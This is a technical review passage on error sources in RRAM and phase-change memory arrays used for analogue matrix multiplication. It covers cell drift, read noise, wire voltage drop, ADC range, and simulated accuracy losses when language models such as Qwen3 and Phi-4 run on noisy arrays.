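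The last fixed error is that current through an RRAM cell rises faster than voltage. *ReRAM-aware Model Finetuning addressing I-V Non-linearity and Retention Errors* (Lin, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) models this by replacing x with its hyperbolic sine, sinh(x). The current is 4% too high at x = 0.5, 18% at x = 1 and 81% at x = 2, so large inputs count for too much. Lower voltages reduce the distortion but give smaller currents, which noise disturbs more easily. Chips that feed in the input one binary digit at a time avoid the problem. The curve has much the same shape for all cells of one type, so developers can include it in a model's training. They can't do this with one chip's programming errors unless they train for that chip.

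### Errors that change with time

Just after a write, some of the oxygen vacancies that form the filament move again and shift the conductance, which engineers call relaxation. On NeuRRAM, most of it happened within a second, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 µS. The ±1 µS window adds little to this error. If final values are spread evenly across the window, it contributes about 0.6 µS, bringing the total to 2.9 µS. Falcone and colleagues' cells are steadier, so the narrow 0.2% window is worth using. Ten minutes after writing with it, the standard deviation had grown from below 0.1 to 0.6 µS. By the same calculation, the 2% window could have left about twice that.

 

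Relaxation can cause a cell to fail a check it has already passed. *Experimental Investigation of Programmed State Stability in OxRAM Resistive Memories* (2018) reports tests on five RRAM cells from the Belgian research centre imec, over 1,000 write cycles. Under one writing scheme, up to 55% of the low-resistance states that had passed their check no longer met it one second later. Cells could pass by a narrow margin, so a small shift was enough to make them fail.

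*A Fully Digital Relaxation-Aware Analog Programming Technique for HfOx RRAM Arrays* (2023) tested a five-second wait between pulse and check on an 8 × 8 array, which removed the effect of relaxation that happens within that time. The designers of the NeuRRAM chip instead went over the whole array three times and rewrote any cell that had moved out of its window, which cut the standard deviation from 2.8 to about 2 µS. They then waited at least 30 minutes before testing any network. By then, most of the relaxation was over and the remaining error behaved much like a fixed one.

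*Thermal Heating in ReRAM Crossbar Arrays* (2022) gives a formula for the settling of a cell's resistance:

R(t) = α · exp(−(t/τ)^β) + γ.

Here γ is the resistance at which the cell settles, α is how far the resistance still has to shift, τ sets the time scale and β sets how stretched the curve is. With τ = 1 second and β = 1, the shift is almost complete after 10 seconds. With β = 0.5, about 4% of it remains, because the resistance shifts quickly at first and then slowly when the curve is stretched.

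Retention loss is the slow change in conductance over days and years. Falcone and colleagues found that conductances had dropped by 0.7 µS on average after an hour, whatever the starting value. They followed one level, 50 µS, for a week and extrapolated the trend to ten years with a straight line against the logarithm of time. In their simulation of a 64 × 64 multiplication, the root-mean-square error rose from 0.06 one second after writing to an extrapolated 0.2 after ten years.

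The least stable conductances differ from one kind of RRAM cell to another. Falcone and colleagues found the same spread at every level. On the 8 × 8 array, the lowest and highest levels hardly changed in 1,000 seconds. Lin and colleagues fitted a formula to measurements of cells made in the Sky130 manufacturing process, taken 20 hours after writing. It gives a standard deviation of 2.8 µS for a cell at 20 µS but 0.55 µS for one at 75 µS. A noise model based on one manufacturer's cells may therefore be wrong for another's, both in the size of the errors and in how they vary with conductance.

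Heat makes vacancies move faster, and it also changes a cell's conductance while the cell is hot. The thermal study cites tests of titanium-oxide cells between −5 and 70 °C in which temperature changed the relaxation time. Falcone and colleagues cite earlier work on cells similar to theirs, which drifted by less than 4% in 72 hours at 85 °C. They took their own measurements at room temperature, which is cooler than the inside of a busy processor.

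### Errors that are new at every reading

Two readings of the same cell give slightly different currents. Falcone and colleagues put this read noise at 0.2% to 2% of the target conductance for cells like theirs, which is 0.1 to 1 µS for a cell at 50 µS. In some cells the current jumps between two levels, probably because a defect near the filament repeatedly captures and releases an electron. The published range does not separate these jumps from smoother noise.

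Read noise is the only error in the table that repeated readings can reduce. Averaging four independent readings halves the noise but requires four conversions. Slow jumps are harder to average out because the cell may stay at the same level for several readings in a row.

Read noise can also turn into a fixed error, because write-and-verify stops as soon as one reading falls inside the window, even if the true conductance lies outside it. In *HARP*'s (2026) simulations of small image classifiers, ordinary cell-by-cell checking preserved accuracy only while the read noise stayed below about 0.2 of the step between neighbouring levels. At 0.8 of a step, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, fell by more than 20%. Checking combinations of cells in a column together averages out much of the noise, and kept the loss under 3%.

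### The standard noise model

Most simulations of large models compress all this into one line. The stored weight is the intended weight plus random noise:

W_stored = W + σ · W_max · τ,

where W_max is the largest absolute weight in the block, τ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each weight, and σ sets the noise level. With σ = 5% and a largest weight of 0.4, every weight in the block gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.

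The same σ can mean different amounts of noise in different studies, depending on the block of weights used to set the scale. Büchel and colleagues scale the noise to the largest weight in each column and use a σ of 2% to 3% when they train models to tolerate it. Karfakis and Gupta scale it to the largest weight in a whole 512 × 512 array. The same σ usually produces more noise with the array-wide scale, because the largest of 262,144 weights tends to be bigger than the largest of the 512 in one column.

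The table gives rough estimates of σ for real cells, based on the measurements above. Each weight is stored in two cells, so σ is their combined error divided by the conductance range, assuming the two errors are independent.

| Cells | Standard deviation of one cell | Conductance range | Noise, as a share of the largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRRAM, after three rounds of writing | 2 µS | 1 to 40 µS | about 7% |
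| Falcone and colleagues, after 10 minutes | 0.6 µS | 10 to 90 µS | about 1% |
| Sky130 cells in Lin and colleagues, after 20 hours | 0.5 to 3 µS | about 17 to 77 µS | about 1% for the smallest weights, 5% for the largest |

The NeuRRAM figure is probably a little high, since cells near the minimum are likely to move less. Even so, the two best-documented sources of RRAM noise differ about sevenfold, and simulations of language models use both. Karfakis and Gupta take their noise from cells of Falcone and colleagues' type, while Büchel and colleagues take theirs from NeuRRAM, so the two studies' "RRAM" results describe quite different hardware.

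The model also leaves out stuck cells, and it treats every error as independent of its neighbours and of the weight's size. The NeuRRAM team found that relaxation does not follow a normal distribution near the minimum conductance, so they trained networks with noise drawn from the distribution they had measured. Under that noise, a classifier given ordinary training scored 25% on CIFAR-10, and one trained with the noise scored 86%. Feng and colleagues used noise fitted to a chip, and it almost exactly matched measurements they had held back.

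### What one large weight does to its neighbours

The noise in a weight depends on the largest weight in its block and not on the weight itself, so one outlier makes every other weight in the block noisier. Suppose typical weights are around 0.1 and the largest is 0.4. With a range of 39 µS, as on NeuRRAM, a typical weight becomes a conductance difference of about 10 µS, so an error of 2 µS is about a fifth of the weight.

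If a single weight is changed to 2.0, the full 39 µS has to represent 2.0, so a weight of 0.1 becomes a difference of only 2 µS. The cells are as noisy as before, but the error is now as large as the 0.1 weight itself. In the formula, W_max has risen fivefold, and so has the noise on all the other weights.

This most affects matrices with a few large entries among many small ones. In Vo and colleagues' simulations, the best material had an error of 2% on the first test matrix but 64% on a second that was close to the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). In the standard model, a σ of 8% would produce an error that large on a 66 × 66 identity matrix, because the noise from each row's 65 near-zero entries adds to its one useful product.

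Using smaller arrays limits the damage from an outlier weight. Büchel and colleagues point out that when each array has its own scale, an outlier affects only the weights in its own array. Developers can also clip large weights during training or rearrange the matrix so that no weight is much larger than the rest.

### How phase-change memory differs

Phase-change memory has programming error and read noise too, but its drift is different. Its conductance falls roughly as a power of time:

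G(t) = G₀ · (t/t₀)^(−ν),

where G₀ is the conductance at a reference time t₀ and ν is the drift exponent. To see the size of the effect, take ν = 0.05 and t₀ = 1 second. The cell keeps 57% of its conductance after a day and 42% after a year.

All the cells lose a similar fraction, so multiplying the array's output by one gain factor, here 1/0.42 (about 2.4), restores most of the result. Karfakis and Gupta calculate such a factor in advance from the expected drift, without measuring the chip. But ν varies between cells, so after a year and with the correction, a cell with ν = 0.04 would be 19% too high and a cell with ν = 0.06 would be 16% too low. The gain also amplifies any read noise by the same factor.

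RRAM has no such dominant trend. The cells Falcone and colleagues measured lost about 0.7 µS on average, whatever their conductance, and an equal loss in both cells of a pair cancels when the chip subtracts one from the other. The random spread remains, and a single gain factor cannot correct it.

Results from Karfakis and Gupta are consistent with this. They simulated ResNet-50, an image classifier that normally scores 76%, on both memories and tested an older correction that re-estimates the network's internal averages. When they applied the correction only once, a second after writing, accuracy after five days was 7.2% on PCM and 42.7% on RRAM. When they reapplied it at the time of reading, accuracy was 5.2 points below that of their own method on PCM and 13.5 points below on RRAM. PCM drifts further than RRAM, but recalibration recovers more of its loss.

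Drift does more harm when a design stores weights with an offset instead of in pairs. In the earlier example, the column gave 16, and subtracting 12 left the right answer, 4. If the cells lose 5%, the column gives 15.2 and the answer is 3.2, which is 20% too low. A pair of cells would have given 3.8. A reference column that drifts with the others can give a better correction than a fixed offset, but any noise in it enters every output of the array.

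The two memories also differ in which weights are noisiest. In the PCM chip that Büchel and colleagues model, cells with higher conductance have more noise, though less relative to their signal. In the Sky130 RRAM, cells with higher conductance have less noise in absolute terms.

### Adapting a network to its cells

A June 2026 study by Lin and colleagues stores small weights in cells at high conductance, where the noise is lower. NeuRRAM stores a weight of zero as two cells at minimum conductance. The study instead sets both cells to the maximum and lowers one of them to represent a positive or negative weight. By its fitted formula, the noise on a zero weight is then about 0.7 µS, compared with 4.3 µS when both cells are at the minimum of their range. Most weights in a trained network are small, so most of them benefit. The drawback is that nearly every cell conducts strongly, which uses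 more energy and increases the voltage lost along the wires.

They then fine-tuned existing networks in simulation. The training included the sinh curve, with the input range chosen so that accuracy initially fell by about 10%, and added a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of a weight. With their constants, the penalty is about 35 times as large for the largest weight as for a zero weight. It helped mainly by shrinking the largest weights, which lowers the noise on all the others.

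| Network | Task | Original score | Simulated RRAM, 20 hours after writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | images | 69.76 | 70.12 |
| DeiT-Tiny | images | 72.20 | 72.87 |
| MobileNetV3-large | images | 74.28 | 73.89 |
| MobileNetV3-small | images | 67.21 | 65.64 |
| MobileBERT | questions about a text | 78.84 | 78.25 |
| TinyBERT | questions about a text | 77.09 | 76.60 |

The gains for ResNet-18 and DeiT-Tiny could come from extra training rather than noise. Lin and colleagues trained the image networks for 50 more passes through the data, and the original scores come from networks without that training. They suggest that bigger networks tolerate noise better because they have more redundancy, but the evidence is thin, since DeiT-Tiny did better than MobileNetV3-large although the two are about the same size. The largest network in the study, MobileBERT, has 24.6 million weights, and a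 70-billion-weight language model has nearly 3,000 times as many.

The fitted noise formula also slightly underestimates the noise, because it leaves out the noise of the cell that stays at maximum conductance. That noise is negligible for a large weight but accounts for half the variance of a weight near zero.

Lin and colleagues also estimated how long MobileNetV3-small would stay within 3 points of its original accuracy. The estimate was about 5 hours with the weakest penalty and more than 30 months with the strongest, which also lowered the accuracy at the start. The longer estimate assumes that the variance keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of time. The simulation included the cells' curved response and retention errors, but not errors from the wires and converters.

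## Errors that grow when many currents are added at once

Each cell has its own error, whether the chip reads it alone or with hundreds of others. But the errors from wires and converters depend heavily on row parallelism, the number of rows that are on at once.

Most of the efficiency also comes from row parallelism. Reading a column takes one conversion, however many cells feed current into it. A column of 256 cells therefore needs one conversion for its 256 multiplications if all the rows are on, but 32 conversions if only 8 rows are on at a time. In Ielmini and Pedretti's comparison, an RRAM array overtakes a digital chip designed for matrix multiplication at a matrix size of about 128 and is ten times faster above 512. Designers therefore want to turn on as many rows at once as the errors allow.

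### Random errors add as a square root

In the simplest array, every cell and every input is either on or off. A column's current divided by the current through a single cell that is on should then be a whole number, the count of rows where both the input and the cell are on.

Now suppose that the current of each on cell has a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. That is about what NeuRRAM's cells have, with 2 µS of error on a 40 µS range. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the sum of N on cells has a standard deviation of

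0.05 × √N,

measured in units of one cell's current. An ADC that rounds to the nearest whole number gets the wrong answer when the total error exceeds half a unit. For 9 cells the standard deviation is 0.15, so half a unit is 3.3 standard deviations away, and a normal distribution goes beyond that only 0.09% of the time. For 32 cells the standard deviation is 0.28 and the answer is wrong 8% of the time. For 128 cells it is 0.57 and the answer is wrong 38% of the time.

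Most of these mistakes will repeat, because programming errors stay in the cells. The 8% is therefore closer to the share of columns that repeatedly give wrong readings than to the chance that any single reading is wrong.

Large sums aren't bad for a neural network by themselves. An error of 0.57 in a sum of 128 is 0.4%, while an error of 0.15 in a sum of 9 is 1.7%. But real weights have both signs, so many products cancel, and if the signs are roughly random, the result also grows as √N. The error then stays the same size relative to the result, however many rows are on. Splitting the sum doesn't change the error. Adding 4,096 on cells gives a standard deviation of 3.2 whether the currents meet in one column or in 32 columns whose outputs a digital circuit adds up.

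Small groups do make it possible to round the error away. If the error in each group stays below half a unit, rounding removes all of it, and the exact partial sums add up to an exact total. Reading 128 cells in the on state nine at a time takes 15 steps, and all 15 are correct about 98.8% of the time, compared with 62% for a single reading of all 128. Groups of 32 are in between, at 73%. Rounding works only if each cell stores one of a few well-separated levels. If a cell stores a whole weight as a continuous conductance, the sums needn't be whole numbers, so there is nothing to round to and the cell errors stay in the total.

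### Voltage lost along the wires

The metal wires have some resistance, so they lose voltage wherever they carry current. Suppose N cells sit along a column wire, each passing a current I, and let r be the resistance of the wire between one cell and the next. The segment next to the ADC carries the current of all N cells and loses N·I·r. The next segment carries the current of N − 1 cells, and so on down to the last, which carries the current of one. The cell at the far end is behind all of these segments, so it loses

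ΔV = I·r·(N + (N − 1) + … + 1) = I·r·N(N + 1)/2.

With 10 µA per cell and 1 Ω per wire segment, the voltage drop to the far cell is about 5 mV in a 32-cell column and 83 mV in a 128-cell column. If the read voltage is 0.2 V, the far cell in the 128-cell column gets less than 60% of it. Ielmini and Pedretti use the same example and give 8 mV for 128 cells, but their formula, rIN²/2, gives 82 mV.

Doubling the number of cells in a column, N, roughly quadruples the voltage lost and doubles the number of cells affected. The current missing from the sum therefore grows roughly as the cube of N, while random errors grow only as its square root. The average cell in the column loses about two-thirds as much voltage as the farthest cell.

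This first-order estimate assumes that every cell passes the full 10 µA, but a cell that gets less voltage passes less current, which reduces the voltage loss. Solving the circuit with this effect included gives a loss of 61 mV instead of 83 mV at the far end of the 128-cell column, and a total current 21% below the ideal value. For 256 cells, the simple formula gives a loss of 329 mV, which is impossible with only 200 mV applied. In the full solution, that column loses about half its current.

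| Cells on | Random error (standard deviation, in cells) | Wrong after rounding, from random errors alone | Voltage lost at the far cell, first-order estimate | Current missing because of the wire, feedback included (in cells) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.09% | 0.5 mV | 0.01 |
| 32 | 0.28 | 8% | 5 mV | 0.6 |
| 64 | 0.40 | 21% | 21 mV | 4 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 38% | 83 mV | 27 |

When the currents from 32 cells are added, the error from the wire alone is enough to make a sum of 32 read as 31. With 128 cells, the wire error is almost fifty times the random error.

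The voltage losses in the table depend on the assumed wire resistance. *MemIntelli* (2025), a simulator for this kind of hardware, uses 2.93 Ω for a 64 × 64 array, which would nearly triple those losses. Row wires also lose voltage, because each one feeds a cell in every column. In the MemIntelli simulation, the voltage drops along the row, which reduces the output currents.

If every sum came out 21% too low, a designer could correct the outputs by multiplying them by 1.26. Corrections like this work on small arrays. Ielmini and Pedretti describe a chip with arrays of up to 64 rows and 128 columns whose measured outputs agreed well with software after a linear correction for each column, but they add that the correction becomes less effective as arrays grow.

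But the loss depends on the input. In the 128-cell column above, if only every second row is on, the sum is 12% too low instead of 21%, so a gain of 1.26, which corrects the 21% loss, would make it 11% too high. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) reports the same dependence in circuit simulations of arrays with 512 rows. Wire voltage drop was the main remaining error in the sums. It differed between columns and between cells in a column, and it changed with the number of rows on at the time.

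The error also depends on the stored weights. In *RxNN*, Jain, Sengupta and colleagues (2018) simulated 64 × 64 arrays and found that the errors varied noticeably with the inputs but much more with the conductances in the cells. Errors tended to rise a little towards the last column, but the worst error could be in any column, so strengthening the signal only at the far edge would miss many of the large errors.

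The RxNN software accounts for voltage drop along the wires by solving the voltage equations for each array once, which gives an altered set of conductances. Multiplying the inputs by these conductances gives the same currents as the real array. Wire voltage drop therefore amounts to a fixed change in the weights, as long as the cells follow Ohm's law and every row stays connected to its driver. Many chips break the second condition because their access transistors disconnect the rows that are off. The circuit then differs slightly from input to input, so no single set of altered weights describes it exactly.

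The wire error is repeatable. In *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues (2026) classify both wire error and programming error as static, unlike noise and drift. The wire error should be similar on two chips of the same design that hold the same weights. *A Parameter-Agnostic Adaptive Compensation in Memristor-Based Neuromorphic Systems for Parasitic Resistance* reports that random variations of 5% in the resistance at the inputs hardly changed the error, and that small variations in the wires also had a negligible effect.

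### Current through cells that should be off

An off cell still conducts a little. If an on cell conducts R times as well as an off cell, each off cell on an active row adds 1/R of a unit to the sum. Suppose 128 rows are on and only one of the column's cells is. The other 127 add 127/R, and the total depends a great deal on the cells:

- about 1.3 units at a ratio of 100, which Cai, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing Intrinsic Noise in Memristor Hopfield Neural Networks for Combinatorial Optimization*, treat as standard
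- about 3 units at NeuRRAM's ratio of 40
- about 13 units at a ratio of 10, typical of the storage cells on the test chip in *Hardware-Robust In-RRAM-Computing for Object Detection* (2022)

In the last case the column would read 14 when the right answer is 1.

Most of this leakage is easy to remove. The chip can subtract the amount expected for the number of rows that are on, or store each weight as a pair of cells so that the leakage cancels. The variation between off cells remains. If each one leaks 0.05 units on average with a standard deviation of 0.02, then 127 of them contribute a random error of 0.23 units, almost as much as 32 on cells did in the earlier example. The leakage also takes up part of the ADC's range and adds to the current in the wires. In RRAM simulations, *The Lynchpin of In-Memory Computing* (2024) finds that the multiplication error shrinks as the ratio rises above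 12.5.

Current can also take paths that it shouldn't. In an example from the RxNN study, three rows are at 0.2, 0.01 and 0.2 volts, and every cell has a resistance of 20 kΩ. Because the wires have resistance, the column's voltage at the middle row rises above 0.01 volts, and current flows backwards out of the column into that row. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* describes a further problem in arrays without access transistors. Cells that share only a row or only a column with the selected cell get part of the voltage and leak, which disturbs both reading and writing. Switching on fewer rows is therefore much simpler in an array that has transistors to disconnect the others.

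### What the ADC can tell apart

Even with perfect cells and wires, the ADC needs enough levels for all the possible sums. If a cell holds values from 0 to c and an input takes values from 0 to x, then N rows can produce any sum from 0 to N·c·x. Telling all of them apart takes

log₂(N·c·x + 1) bits, rounded up.

With on/off cells and on/off inputs, this gives 4 bits for 9 rows, 6 for 32, 8 for 128 and 9 for 256. With 16-level cells, 256 rows need 12 bits, as in the earlier example. If the chip also fed in whole 8-bit inputs instead of one binary digit at a time, 256 rows would need 20 bits, far more than the 4 to 8 designers usually allow.

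An ADC can use fewer bits than the full range of sums requires because most sums fall far from the extremes. Suppose half the inputs and half the cells are on, at random. The sum over 128 rows then averages 32 with a standard deviation of 4.9, so 99.7% of sums lie between 17 and 47. A 5-bit ADC could give each sum in that range its own value, while covering every possible sum from 0 to 128 would take 8 bits.

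Sums in real networks are less regular, and all the columns of an array often share one ADC range. Suppose one column produces sums of up to 120, the rest stay below 16, and the ADC has 4 bits. If its 16 levels run from 0 to 120, they are 8 apart, so a sum of 3 reads as 0 and a sum of 5 reads as 8. If they run from 0 to 15, every small sum is read exactly, but a sum of 120 reads as 15. No single range suits both kinds of column. Karfakis and Gupta, who simulate 512 × 512 arrays, choose the range that gives the smallest mean squared error on sample data, which usually means clipping a few large sums to read the others more finely. Beforehand, they also apply a mathematical rotation to the outputs so that fewer of them are outliers.

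Mean squared error weighs a sum by its size and by how often it occurs in the sample data, so minimizing it may reduce accuracy on sums that matter to a language model's behaviour. Wan and colleagues found that different calibration inputs gave different output distributions on NeuRRAM, so they calibrated with training data instead of random numbers. A prompt unlike the calibration data could push more sums out of range than the tests did, and the ADC would return its highest or lowest level with no sign that the sum was out of range.

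### What simulations find

The clearest comparison of array sizes comes from Cai and colleagues, who used arrays to solve optimisation problems. Moderate noise helps the search escape poor solutions in such problems, so they wanted to know how much noise an array makes. They simulated arrays from 8 × 8 to 1,024 × 1,024 cells, with 1 Ω of wire per cell and cells of 10 kΩ in their on state. Rounding recovered the exact whole number every time in a 32 × 32 array, but not in a 128 × 128 array. The limit for exact recovery was around 100 × 100 when up to half of the matrix entries were non-zero, and 256 × 256 when fewer than a tenth were.

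These limits are looser than those in the table above, where 32 cells already give wrong answers. The table assumes every cell is on and pushes current in the same direction. In Cai and colleagues' network the inputs are +1 or −1, which cancels much of the current before it builds up in the wire. Signed weights in a neural network should help in the same way if the chip subtracts currents inside the column.

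The RxNN results for whole networks are much less encouraging. The study simulated six image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, plus smaller networks on easier tasks. On 64 × 64 arrays, the accuracy of LeNet, a tiny network that reads handwritten digits, fell by 0.05%. VGG-16 lost 25.6% and ResNet-50 lost 32%, compared with ideal arrays of the same precision. Accuracy fell less on 32 × 32 arrays and least on 16 × 16 arrays, but the smaller arrays used more energy per image in most cases because fewer cells shared each converter.

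Retraining with the simulated errors for just 150 steps recovered about 26% on GoogLeNet but only 8% to 9% on VGG-16 and AlexNet. Jain and colleagues conclude that retraining alone can't recover all the lost accuracy.

The simulated cells were spintronic (magnetic) devices with resistances from 200 kΩ to 1.4 MΩ, at least ten times that of a typical RRAM cell in its on state, so RRAM would draw more current and lose more voltage in the same wires. But the simulation includes several errors at once, and in the smallest arrays most of the error came from DACs that could not hold their voltage under load. The results are better evidence for the trend with array size than for how much accuracy an RRAM chip would lose.

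*Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) simulates RRAM, though for signal processing. Enlarging the tiles from 64 to 1,024 cells a side lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by more than 20 decibels, making the error over ten times larger relative to the signal. The wires reduced RRAM's signal-to-noise ratio by 5 decibels even at the smallest tile size. A more resistive kind of cell, the ferroelectric tunnel junction, degraded considerably less.

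### What built chips do

Chip measurements are much scarcer. Even for NeuRRAM, still the best-documented chip, Wan and colleagues published no curve of error against the number of active rows. The next best evidence is the number of rows that designers choose to switch on at once.

Chips that measure current usually activate only a fraction of their rows per cycle, according to Wan and colleagues, both to limit the total current and to keep the sums within the ADC's range. *LRMP* (Nallathambi, Bose and colleagues, 2024) bases its model on a fabricated RRAM system with 288 arrays of 256 × 256 cells. The model switches on nine rows at a time and reads them with 4-bit ADCs, to avoid rounding and other errors in the partial sums. Each cell holds one bit, so nine rows give sums from 0 to 9, well within the ADC's 16 levels. By the earlier calculation, cells with a 5% error would cause a wrong reading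 less than once in a thousand times even with all nine on, but only 3.5% of the array is in use at any moment.

NeuRRAM, which senses voltage, can use all 256 rows in one cycle. Some current still flows through the cells from higher-voltage rows to lower-voltage ones, so the wires still lose some voltage. The readings must also still be fine, because with 256 equal cells, each one changes the result by only 1/256 of the read voltage, or about 0.8 mV for a read voltage of 0.2 V.

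On CIFAR-10, the NeuRRAM chip scored 83.67% running ResNet-20 on many arrays in parallel, compared with 87.03% for software with 4-bit weights. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the large current that the arrays draw when they work together, which worsens the voltage drop on the input wires. They also found that non-linear errors such as voltage drop can accumulate from layer to layer. Putting the layers on the chip one at a time, and retraining the remaining ones on the chip's measured outputs, raised accuracy by 1.99 percentage points.

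They also compared the chip with a simulation that included only conductance relaxation and the limits of the ADC, the two errors that earlier studies most often modelled. The simulation was 2.32 points too optimistic. The test used a small network on one chip, but simulations of much larger networks may have the same problem. Karfakis and Gupta, for example, include converters, programming error, read noise and drift in their list of error sources, but not wire voltage drop, even though their arrays have 512 rows.

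*Implementation of binarized neural networks immune to device variation and voltage drop* reports measurements of a chip that avoids this problem. Its RRAM cells set the voltages on capacitors, so the sum doesn't depend on a large current in a shared wire. The chip made no errors when the cells had been written with at least 110 µA and read at more than 0.3 V. However, each sum has only 23 inputs, and the weights can take only two values.

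### The price of fewer rows

Switching on fewer rows at once reduces every error in this section. It requires more conversions, but the energy they take depends on the ADC. The table is for a column of 256 on/off cells and one input bit. It uses the earlier assumption that an 8-bit conversion takes 2 pJ and that each extra bit doubles the energy.

| Rows on together | Conversions for the column | Bits needed to tell all sums apart | ADC energy |
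|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 29 | 4 | 3.6 pJ |
| 32 | 8 | 6 | 4 pJ |
| 128 | 2 | 8 | 4 pJ |
| 256 | 1 | 9 | 4 pJ |

The energy is almost the same in every row of the table, because many low-resolution conversions take about as much energy as one high-resolution conversion. If a designer needs exact sums, reading nine rows at a time therefore takes little extra energy on paper. Reading many more rows at once saves substantial energy only if the designer gives up exactness. A single 6-bit reading of all 256 rows would take 0.5 pJ, about a seventh of the energy for the 29 smaller readings, but it could not distinguish sums that differ by less than about four.

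The table also makes small groups look better than they are, because every conversion has some fixed overhead for control circuits and for adding up the partial sums. This overhead doesn't halve with each bit removed. The 29 steps also take time. A chip can make up for that with more ADCs or more copies of each array, but both take area, which is already the main obstacle to fitting a large model.

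Reading fewer rows at once helps less if the cells hold many levels, because the ADC can't drop to 4 bits. In the earlier example of a 7-billion-weight model, reading all 256 rows at once took 440 million conversions and 0.9 mJ per token. Reading nine rows at a time would take nearly 13 billion conversions and, with the same 8-bit ADCs, about 26 mJ. That is more than half the energy PRIMAL's whole simulated accelerator uses per token on a model of similar size.

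Designers can also reduce the voltage drop in the wires directly. The 40-nanometre test chip in *Hardware-Robust In-RRAM-Computing for Object Detection* uses cells made for storage, with an on resistance of about 10 kΩ. Running the access transistors at a low voltage of 0.44 V raises the combined resistance of each cell and its transistor above 100 kΩ. At the same read voltage, the current and the voltage lost in the wires both fall about tenfold, but the weaker currents are harder to tell from noise.

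Another approach is to correct for wire loss when writing the cells. Zhang and Hu (2019), in *Defects Mitigation in Resistive Crossbars for Analog Vector Matrix Multiplication*, simulate tantalum-oxide cells and adjust every conductance until each cell passes the current it would pass with perfect wires. The adjustment happens once, before the weights go into the array, so it adds no work later. Combined with two methods for working around stuck cells, it kept the outputs accurate to about 8 bits even with a tenth of the cells stuck. At 128 × 128, the remaining wire effects again became the main limit. Ielmini and Pedretti also put the limit at about 8 bits, because beyond that the voltage drop in the wires dominates and better cells no longer help.

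Small groups of one-bit cells have their own weakness, which Mannocci and colleagues call noise amplification. When a design spreads an 8-bit weight over eight cells and feeds in an 8-bit input one digit at a time, the digital circuit multiplies each reading by its place value. If the reading for the highest place of both the weight and the input is off by one, the final sum is off by 128 × 128 = 16,384. If typical weights and inputs are around 64, a typical product is 4,096, so this one misreading causes an error as large as four typical products. Turning on all the rows with continuous weights makes nearly every sum slightly wrong, while using nine rows of one-bit cells makes nearly every sum exact but an occasional one badly wrong.

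## What the errors do to language models, and how far they can be repaired

All the studies in this section simulate the arrays. The researchers run an ordinary language model on GPUs, add errors to its weights (and in some studies to its inputs and outputs), and give it standard tests. The simulations include only the errors the researchers chose to add, so models may do worse on real chips than in these tests.

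### What noise does to an unmodified model

*Can We Trust LLMs on Memristors?* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates RRAM running Qwen3 0.6B, a small Alibaba language model with about 600 million weights. ("Memristor" is another name for a resistive cell.) The researchers split each weight matrix into 64 × 64 blocks and applied the standard noise model, with σ between 0.5% and 2% of the largest weight in the block. They ran each setting five times with fresh noise and collected eight answers to every question.

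Without noise, the model solved 51.5% of the competition-style maths problems in MATH-500 on an average try, and about 78% at least once in eight tries. With noise at σ = 2%, these figures fell to 11.4% and 30.9%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the average score fell from 57.1% to 39.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, it fell from 27.0% to 14.7%. Guessing would score 25%, so many of the noisy model's answers probably named no option.

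At the lowest noise level, one of the six scores rose from 73.9% to 75.3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a little noise can help a model, but such a small gain on only one score could easily be luck.

The simulation also includes a mild form of stuck cells. Wu and colleagues treat each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number and flip each of its seven fraction bits with a probability of 1%. This changes about 7% of the weights, but always by less than a factor of two, for example from 0.028 to 0.0295. A real stuck cell can turn a weight near zero into the largest one in the array. The mild faults alone lowered the MATH-500 score from 51.5% to 47.5%, so the noise caused most of the drop at σ = 2%.

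Wu and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 to sort the wrong answers into numerical errors, logical errors, missing final answers and everything else. As the noise grew, more responses lacked a final answer. The noisy model lost track of its reasoning and often kept writing.

These long answers use a lot of energy. Wu and colleagues estimate that MATH-500 takes 1.43 joules on a GPU and 0.03 joules on noise-free arrays, presumably per answer. The arrays used 0.04 joules with σ = 0.5%, but 2.63 joules with σ = 2%, more than the GPU. Noise doesn't increase the energy per token, so the answers must have become tens of times longer. By the same estimates, the arrays would use as much energy as the GPU if their answers were about 48 times as long as without noise.

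Büchel and colleagues estimate that an analogue system running Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, would be 3.6 times as energy-efficient as an idealised GPU that is never idle. That advantage would disappear if the analogue system's answers were 3.6 times as long.

Maths scores fell most in their study too. They simulated noise measured on a PCM chip, without changing the model. Phi-3-mini's score on ARC-Easy, multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, fell only from 91.1% to 89.0%. On GSM8K, school maths problems that require a written solution, it fell from 79.9% to 58.5%. The GSM8K score of Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model from Meta, fell from 45.8% to 22.6%.

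The likely reason is that a written solution has many steps and one bad step can spoil it. Suppose noise lowers the chance of getting a step right from 99% to 95%. That barely affects a one-step question, but the chance of getting 20 steps right in a row falls from 82% to 36%. On a multiple-choice test like ARC, the model doesn't write a solution. Researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the options, and its answer is correct as long as the right option has the highest one.

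Even a much larger model can lose most of its accuracy. Karfakis and Gupta simulated Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, on RRAM one day after writing, with 6-bit ADCs and a single ADC range for each array. Its average over four multiple-choice tests fell from 74.4% to 27.0%, little better than guessing. For an image classifier on the same simulated cells, they report a weight precision that corresponds to noise of about 3% of the largest weight. The cells probably caused much of Phi-4's drop, because it scored almost twice as high on simulated PCM as on RRAM when both used 4-bit ADCs. In a separate PCM test with 8-bit converters and a range fitted to each layer, the converters lowered Phi-3-mini's score by only 3.6 points beyond the loss from cell noise.

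### Repairs that leave the weights alone

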